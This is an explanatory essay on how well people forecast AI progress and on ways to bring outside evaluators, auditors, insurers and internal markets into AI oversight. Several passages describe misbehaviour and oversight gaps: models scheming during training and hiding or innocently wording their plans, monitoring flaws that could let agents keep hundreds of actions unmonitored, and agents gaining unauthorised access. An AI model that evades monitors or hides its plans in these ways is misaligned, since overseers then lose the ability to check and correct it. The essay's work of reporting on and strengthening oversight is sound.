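The organisers hoped discussion would bring the two groups' views closer together. They put participants in teams and offered money for accuracy, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results. Participants also had a reason to share their best arguments. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views.

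Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their opinion when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. They note in support that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. But the superforecasters did not change their forecasts either, and the same explanation could apply to them.

### Who was right in the short term?

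By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and specialists in the relevant field were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further out. Four of the questions concerned AI's performance on difficult tests.

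| What AI achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the probabilities in each column are multiplied, the four results together are about 65 times as likely under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so someone who underestimated that improvement would have got all four wrong. Each result on its own is between two and four times as likely under the specialists' forecasts.

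Specialists did worse than superforecasters on two questions about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Specialists also predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. On all six of these questions, specialists expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The specialists' forecasts may reflect how people see their own field as much as what they know about it.

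Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the rule. The Institute also found that the most accurate quarter of participants on the 38 questions were not reliably more or less worried about extinction than the rest, so the short-term results cannot settle the dispute about long-term risk.

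### The expert panel of 2026

The Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys specialists, superforecasters and the public. In the spring of 2026 it asked them about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Researchers find the horizon by timing skilled people on a range of tasks, then checking how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. An 80% horizon of two hours means the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

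When the survey opened on 20 April, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median specialist expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. Most of the growth forecasters expected over eight months had appeared in under three weeks. The Institute concluded in another 2026 report that the median expert is probably underestimating AI progress substantially.

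Superforecasters now expect faster progress than specialists on some questions. Their median date for AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours is 2028, two years before the specialists'. Both groups think there is an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, an AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. If most of the panel does agree before 2100, the median specialist expects this by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

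The panel's specialists are a broader group than the tournament's, so the change since 2022 does not show that superforecasters overtook the same specialists. But among people who answered the panel's questions in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact about twice as much as specialists did, so they seem to have responded more strongly to being wrong.

LEAP's panel separates people in industry from academics. *Wave 2* (2025), a report on one of its surveys, lists 57 industry professionals, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports no systematic differences between these groups' forecasts in the early surveys, though the median specialist expected much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies do. If working in the industry greatly improved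 people's knowledge of what was coming, we would expect their forecasts to differ at least somewhat from those of the other groups. But the industry professionals may not all work for companies that build the most advanced models, and those who do may be too few to affect the group's median.

The AI Impacts surveys, another well-known source of forecasts, recruit people who have published at leading AI conferences, so their overall results mix company staff with academics.

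### Predictions that fell due

Company leaders' forecasts are easier to identify. In March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. A photo caption in Fore's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025) soon dropped the caution about the second date, stating that AI would be writing all code within a year.

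About seven months after the prediction, Amodei told an interviewer that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said this was true on many teams, but not uniformly.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, examined the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Its author generously took the prediction to be only about Anthropic, and relied on Amodei's public statements and on private conversations with employees. The author estimated that AI was writing about half the lines added to Anthropic's shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share would be closer to 90% if it included all useful code, even single-use scripts.

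This judge had predicted that Amodei would be wrong, and so was not neutral. But the author also thinks there is about a 20% chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years, so a wish to belittle AI is unlikely to explain the verdict. In the post, the author estimates that Amodei's prediction would come true 9 to 15 months after he made it, several months later than he had said.

Others judged the prediction more casually. After six months, the technology news site The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the prediction after a year. Its author had expected to find it laughable but decided that Amodei had oversimplified and was otherwise not far wrong.

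Even with an accurate forecast of the share of code AI will write, we would know little about how much faster people will work. Redwood Research guesses that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

OpenAI's goal of an automated "research intern" had a clearer deadline, but the assessment of whether OpenAI met it was even less independent. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human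 direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether its agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to step in at least once. Those tasks are also shorter than the "few days" in the definition.

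OpenAI's other figures mostly measure how much its agents are used. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 days for each day that its research staff worked, and staff were running more experiments than ever. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and does not expect overall progress to speed up by as much as these figures.

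It is unclear whether OpenAI forecast this well, because "plausible" could mean a 20% or an 80% chance. OpenAI also had much control over the outcome, since it built the system, decided what counted as an intern and graded the result. Company managers have a similar advantage when they forecast earnings that they can later adjust.

Mark Zuckerberg's April 2025 forecast is even harder to score. He said AI would do "maybe half the development" on one Meta project, probably within the next year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). Half the development could mean half the lines of code, half the working hours or half the decisions.

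Anthropic has made a much larger prediction that can soon be checked. In March 2025, it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. One of the properties it listed was intellectual ability matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts. The expert panel defines general intelligence differently, but its median date is more than 20 years later, so at least one of the two forecasts is probably badly wrong.

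### Programmers who thought they were faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial at METR that tested whether people who use AI know how much it helps them. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI.

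METR also asked 34 economists and 54 AI researchers to predict the result and offered them up to $50 or $100 for accuracy. The table shows each group's answer for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| AI researchers' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

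AI increased the time the programmers took by 19%, but they still believed it had sped them up by 20%. The estimate is imprecise because the study had so few people, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time. Even a 2% increase is far from what anyone expected.

The programmers were better at comparing tasks. Their time estimates correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. AI slowed them down most on the tasks where they had expected the least help, and did not slow them down on those where they had expected the most. Like the workers in Hendren's study who exaggerated their risk of losing their jobs, they had useful private information but were poorly calibrated.

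Experience may have failed to correct the programmers' estimates because they never saw how long their AI-assisted tasks would have taken without AI. Some of them also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for working faster. This trial is one reason METR doubted the staff survey in Anthropic's risk report.

The outside forecasters did even worse than the programmers, although they had a financial incentive to be accurate and knew how METR had designed the trial. The experts in AI and the experts in economics gave almost the same forecast, so expertise in AI was no advantage over expertise in economics. The AI experts included both academics and people from leading AI companies, but Becker and colleagues do not report those two groups' forecasts separately.

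Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other programmers. The programmers they studied knew their large, mature projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. They also used AI tools from early 2025, which have improved since.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning programmers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

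METR considers even these figures unreliable because of selection. More programmers refused to take part, both because they did not want to do half their work without AI and because METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. For example, if AI saves 50% of the time on four in ten equally long tasks and 10% on the rest, the true average saving is 26%. If programmers hold back half of the tasks where AI helps most, the measured average will be only 20%.

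METR therefore thinks the real benefit is probably larger than its estimates, but does not know by how much. Some programmers report very large gains, but the first trial is a good reason not to rely on such reports. If the 18% figure for the returning programmers is about right, their original forecast of 24% may have been a year or so too early rather than unfounded.

### Which way do the errors run?

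Outside forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI's test results would improve. Superforecasters and specialists both did so in 2022, and the panel's forecasts of 2026 already look too low. Amodei made the opposite mistake and expected AI to take over programming too soon. One clear case can't establish a bias among company leaders in general, and there is very little evidence about their staff's forecasts.

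Forecast accuracy seems to depend on what people are forecasting as well as where they work. The economists in METR's trial worked outside AI companies, yet they greatly overestimated how useful AI would be. A model can do very well on a test and still save little time for someone who has to check its work.

Knowledge of unreleased models would lead company staff to expect, correctly, faster progress than outsiders do. Suppose time horizons double every six months and a company starts using a model three months before the public hears of it. Outsiders' estimate of the current time horizon will then be about 30% too low. That error matters a great deal in a forecast for the end of the year but hardly at all in one for 2050. If access alone explained the difference between their forecasts, insiders would be more accurate over short periods and would agree with outsiders about the distant future.

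Selection would also make staff expect faster progress without making them more accurate. Someone who thinks AI will soon transform the world has more reason to join an AI company than someone who thinks it will take 50 years. Such people would predict early dates for both near-term and distant developments, and would often be too early. Specialists in extinction risk may likewise have chosen the subject because they already thought the risk was high. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on political questions, where predicting little change is often right, and that habit could have misled them about AI.

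Public predictions by company leaders are a poor way to tell these explanations apart, because leaders also benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress. A better test would privately ask staff and outsiders the same dated questions, then score the answers, grouping employees by how long they had worked at the company. If new recruits gave the same early dates as colleagues with years of access, they probably held those views before they joined.

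## Which arrangements join inside knowledge to outside impartiality?

Insiders usually know more about a risk, but outsiders usually have less reason to want a particular answer. Developers and lawmakers are trying several ways to combine these advantages. An AI developer can let outside evaluators work inside the company, hire an auditor, buy insurance, or run a market in which its staff bet on what will happen.

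| | What the assessor sees | Who pays | What the assessor loses by being wrong | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems, documents and some staff | Donors or the developer | Reputation | Short pilots found real faults, but nobody has tested the risk estimates |
| Auditor | Whatever the contract or the law allows | Usually the developer | Reputation, perhaps a lawsuit | Strong for factory pollution under the right rules, none yet for AI |
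| Insurer | What the customer discloses and inspections reveal | The customer | Money, up to the policy limit | Good for frequent losses, poor for rare disasters |
| Staff in an internal market | What they learn at work | The company | A prize | Beat company experts on business questions, with some optimism |

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have mostly examined AI models remotely, by sending them questions. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that developers should also host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. The paper comes from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work on the premises of the companies they check.

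METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 illustrates what inside access can add. METR found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's systems mislabel the activity of the company's own AI agents, so monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues that outsiders should also examine models during training. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo worries that a model may start scheming partway through training and later stop writing down its plans, or learn to word them innocently. Someone who tested only the finished model would then find nothing wrong. Behaviour can change a lot during training. In one training run of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2%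 to over 20%.

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle before they begin.

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models pursue the intended aims |
| How do they gather information? | Through the same systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work |
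| How long does the assessment last? | It runs continuously |
| When does it take place? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| What terms govern it? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance |
| What do evaluators publish? | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body |

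Charnock and colleagues would let developers redact sensitive information but not findings that merely look bad. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, makes a similar demand and adds conditions on financial independence. It would bar evaluators from belonging to an AI company, doing other significant business with it, or accepting payment that depends on their findings. The letter also calls for funding that would continue after an unwelcome report.

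These conditions would leave the evaluator with less to gain or lose from a particular verdict, but they wouldn't add an incentive to be accurate, because nobody can check whether a rating such as "low" was right.

### What the companies have agreed to

Dario Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. By mid-October, six METR employees had roughly the same equipment, office space and access at Anthropic as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

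Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The joint group seems to conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other business.

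METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its risk assessments. It still depends on AI companies, which it says give it access and tokens to use their models for free.

OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence because it is confidential, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

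METR will study OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

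A pilot at OpenAI provides some evidence that embedded evaluators find faults. METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at the company between 21 July and 11 August. They found several previously unknown weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

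Access to private data can also change an outsider's view of a developer's report. METR's November review of Anthropic drew on about 11 weeks of work with such data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" how much the company's progress was speeding up. This access also let METR discount some of what insiders believed. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

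Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions to that review. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right about other developers, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

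### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

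Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

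OpenAI rejects this account. It said an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that the company had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including continued work with outside evaluators.

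Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI's statements did not describe the information or what the three did with it. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but the November agreement suggests that it did not.

He also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Such fear could make evaluators less effective even if the dismissals were justified. Apollo's terms require the evaluators to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved, even if the employee approaches them, so someone who worries about losing their job is unlikely to start one.

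### Auditors whom the developer hires

An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for third-party auditors, defines four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

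Unlike a verdict, an assurance level describes how thoroughly the auditor looked. METR accepted a "low" rating in one part of Anthropic's August report after a light reading, and in another part after 11 weeks with private data. A reader who saw only the ratings would give both the same weight.

New rules increasingly call for outside assessment, but most let the developer choose the assessor. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. The developer appoints the evaluators, and may go without them if a proper search finds nobody suitable. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit whether they comply with it. A developer that retains an auditor normally chooses and pays that auditor.

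California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. A developer would have picked its certifier from the approved list and presumably paid it, which could have led certifiers to compete by being lenient, as rating agencies did. AB 1405, another Californian bill from 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register makes it easier to remove bad auditors, but a developer can still choose the most lenient of those that remain.

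Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord lets the companies choose the auditor or evaluator.

None of these arrangements follows the reform in Gujarat, where factories had to accept an auditor chosen at random and paid from a central fund. AI developers could pay into such a fund, and a public body could assign the evaluators. Random assignment would achieve less than it did in Gujarat, because only a handful of organisations can do the work and each developer would soon have dealt with all of them. But the reform also involved repeating some of the measurements, which would work fairly well for AI. A second team could search the same agent records, or attack the same monitoring system, and see what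 the first team had missed.

Evidence from American banking suggests that whom an assessor answers to matters even when the company cannot choose its assessor. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared their ratings of the same banks and found that federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, so the leniency was probably a mistake. The researchers found no sign that state supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks. State supervisors seem to have given more weight to the local economy, which a harsh rating might have hurt.

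### Insurers

An insurer is an outsider with a stake in estimating the risk accurately. It can also demand private information before agreeing to a price, and a company that wants cover has a reason to provide it. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, for example, built its business on inspecting the boilers it insured.

Insurers do not always look so closely. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith (2007) interviewed people who buy and sell insurance covering company directors against lawsuits. They found that insurers tried to price the risk but did almost nothing to monitor the companies afterwards. It may be cheaper for an insurer to charge a slightly higher premium than to find out what is wrong at a company.

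Insurers learn to price a risk from claims, and AI catastrophes have produced none. An insurer that covered ten AI developers for three years without a disaster would still barely know whether each one's yearly risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, because the chance of seeing no disaster would be 74% at the higher risk and 99.7% at the lower one. Insurers may also face the winner's curse, because a developer that takes the cheapest of ten quotes will usually buy from an insurer that has underestimated the risk.

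Insurers also consider only the part of a loss they would have to pay. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion a year, but an insurer that covered only what the developer could pay would expect to pay $1 billion a year.

| | Most it could lose | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone harmed | $20 trillion | $20 billion |
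| The developer | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| An insurer with a $1 billion policy limit | $1 billion | $1 million |

The insurer should charge a little over $1 million. It has no reason to find out whether the disaster would cost $1 billion or $20 trillion, because it would pay the same either way.

Nuclear power has had this problem for decades. American law limits what the industry must pay for an accident to roughly $16 billion. Reactor operators would jointly raise most of that after the accident. Japan sets no limit, but it required the owner of the Fukushima plant to arrange only 120 billion yen of cover. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the accident at 21.5 trillion yen, about 180 times the required cover.

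Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts should make AI developers pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe occurs. If an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, its developer would pay extra damages to reflect the larger risk. Developers, and any insurers who covered such damages, would then have a reason to estimate that risk in advance. But the court would have to decide how likely the catastrophe had been, and nobody can estimate that well.

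Some insurers already insure against ordinary AI failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that can pay out if an AI tool performs much worse than it did in initial tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded around the same time, combines insurance for AI agents with its own safety standard and audits. These products cover failures that happen often enough to measure, so they may lead to good estimates of how often a customer-service chatbot goes wrong.

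Other insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude claims related to AI. In October 2025 it reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one source thought the figure was lower. Even $300 million is tiny compared with the losses in the table.

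An insurer's decision to exclude AI from a policy is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, even though the insurer has money at stake. Insurers avoid both risks they think are large and risks they cannot estimate. They particularly dislike the risk that one fault could cause thousands of claims at once, which is likely when many customers use the same model. Trout, Anderljung and colleagues argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), another GovAI paper, that insuring AI agents on a large scale will require shared systems for pricing the risks.

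### Markets for employees

A company can also try to correct its staff's biases by letting them bet. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous producer of basic materials. Employees bet on questions such as how many cars Ford would sell. The markets were more accurate than the companies' expert forecasters, cutting the average squared error by as much as 25%, which is equivalent to cutting the typical error by about 13%.

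Google's internal prediction market was too optimistic about Google. The market's inefficiencies generally shrank over time, and experienced or previously successful traders tended to bet against them. Google got this improvement from its own employees, without revealing its secrets to outsiders.

An earlier study of the Google market by Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2009) found that traders underpriced extreme outcomes, a bias that matters more for judging danger. Traders were also more optimistic on days when Google's share price was rising, and new employees were more biased than others. An AI company that was hiring quickly and preparing to sell shares would have the same conditions.

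An AI developer could still learn from such a market, for example by asking whether an agent will gain access to an outside system without permission in the next six months, or whether embedded evaluators will get past the monitoring. If trading were anonymous, employees could express doubts they would not share in an interview. But the staff who know most may also be able to influence the result, and a company might not want a written record that its own employees put the chance of a serious incident at 40%.

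### The case against bringing in outsiders

Outside assessment takes time from people who could be making systems safer. Evaluators need vetting, equipment and supervision, and engineers have to answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to far outweigh these demands, but acknowledge that evaluators may have to give up other research because so few organisations are qualified. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs criticised Anthropic's arrangement, saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

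Secrecy is a harder problem, since the facts that best reveal a danger may also help a competitor or a criminal. Evaluators who move to a rival could take knowledge with them, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period, like the one year some American bank examiners must wait before working for a bank they supervised. Written findings also create legal risks. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on how hackers had stolen its data. While assessment is voluntary, developers can avoid these risks by keeping evaluators out.

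Evaluators may also be unable to answer the question. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative about a model outside the specific settings of the test. Better access helps only partly, because it lets evaluators see how a company uses today's models but not how next year's will behave.

Outside assessment could make things worse if people treat a clean report as proof of safety. Scott Sagan (2004), a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, warned that adding guards can reduce security if each relies on the others. Suppose a developer's own safety team catches 80% of serious faults, and outside evaluators catch 30% of both the faults the team finds and those it misses. Together they catch 86%. But if the team becomes less careful because someone else is checking, and catches only 70%, the two together catch 79%, less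 than the 80% the team caught alone.
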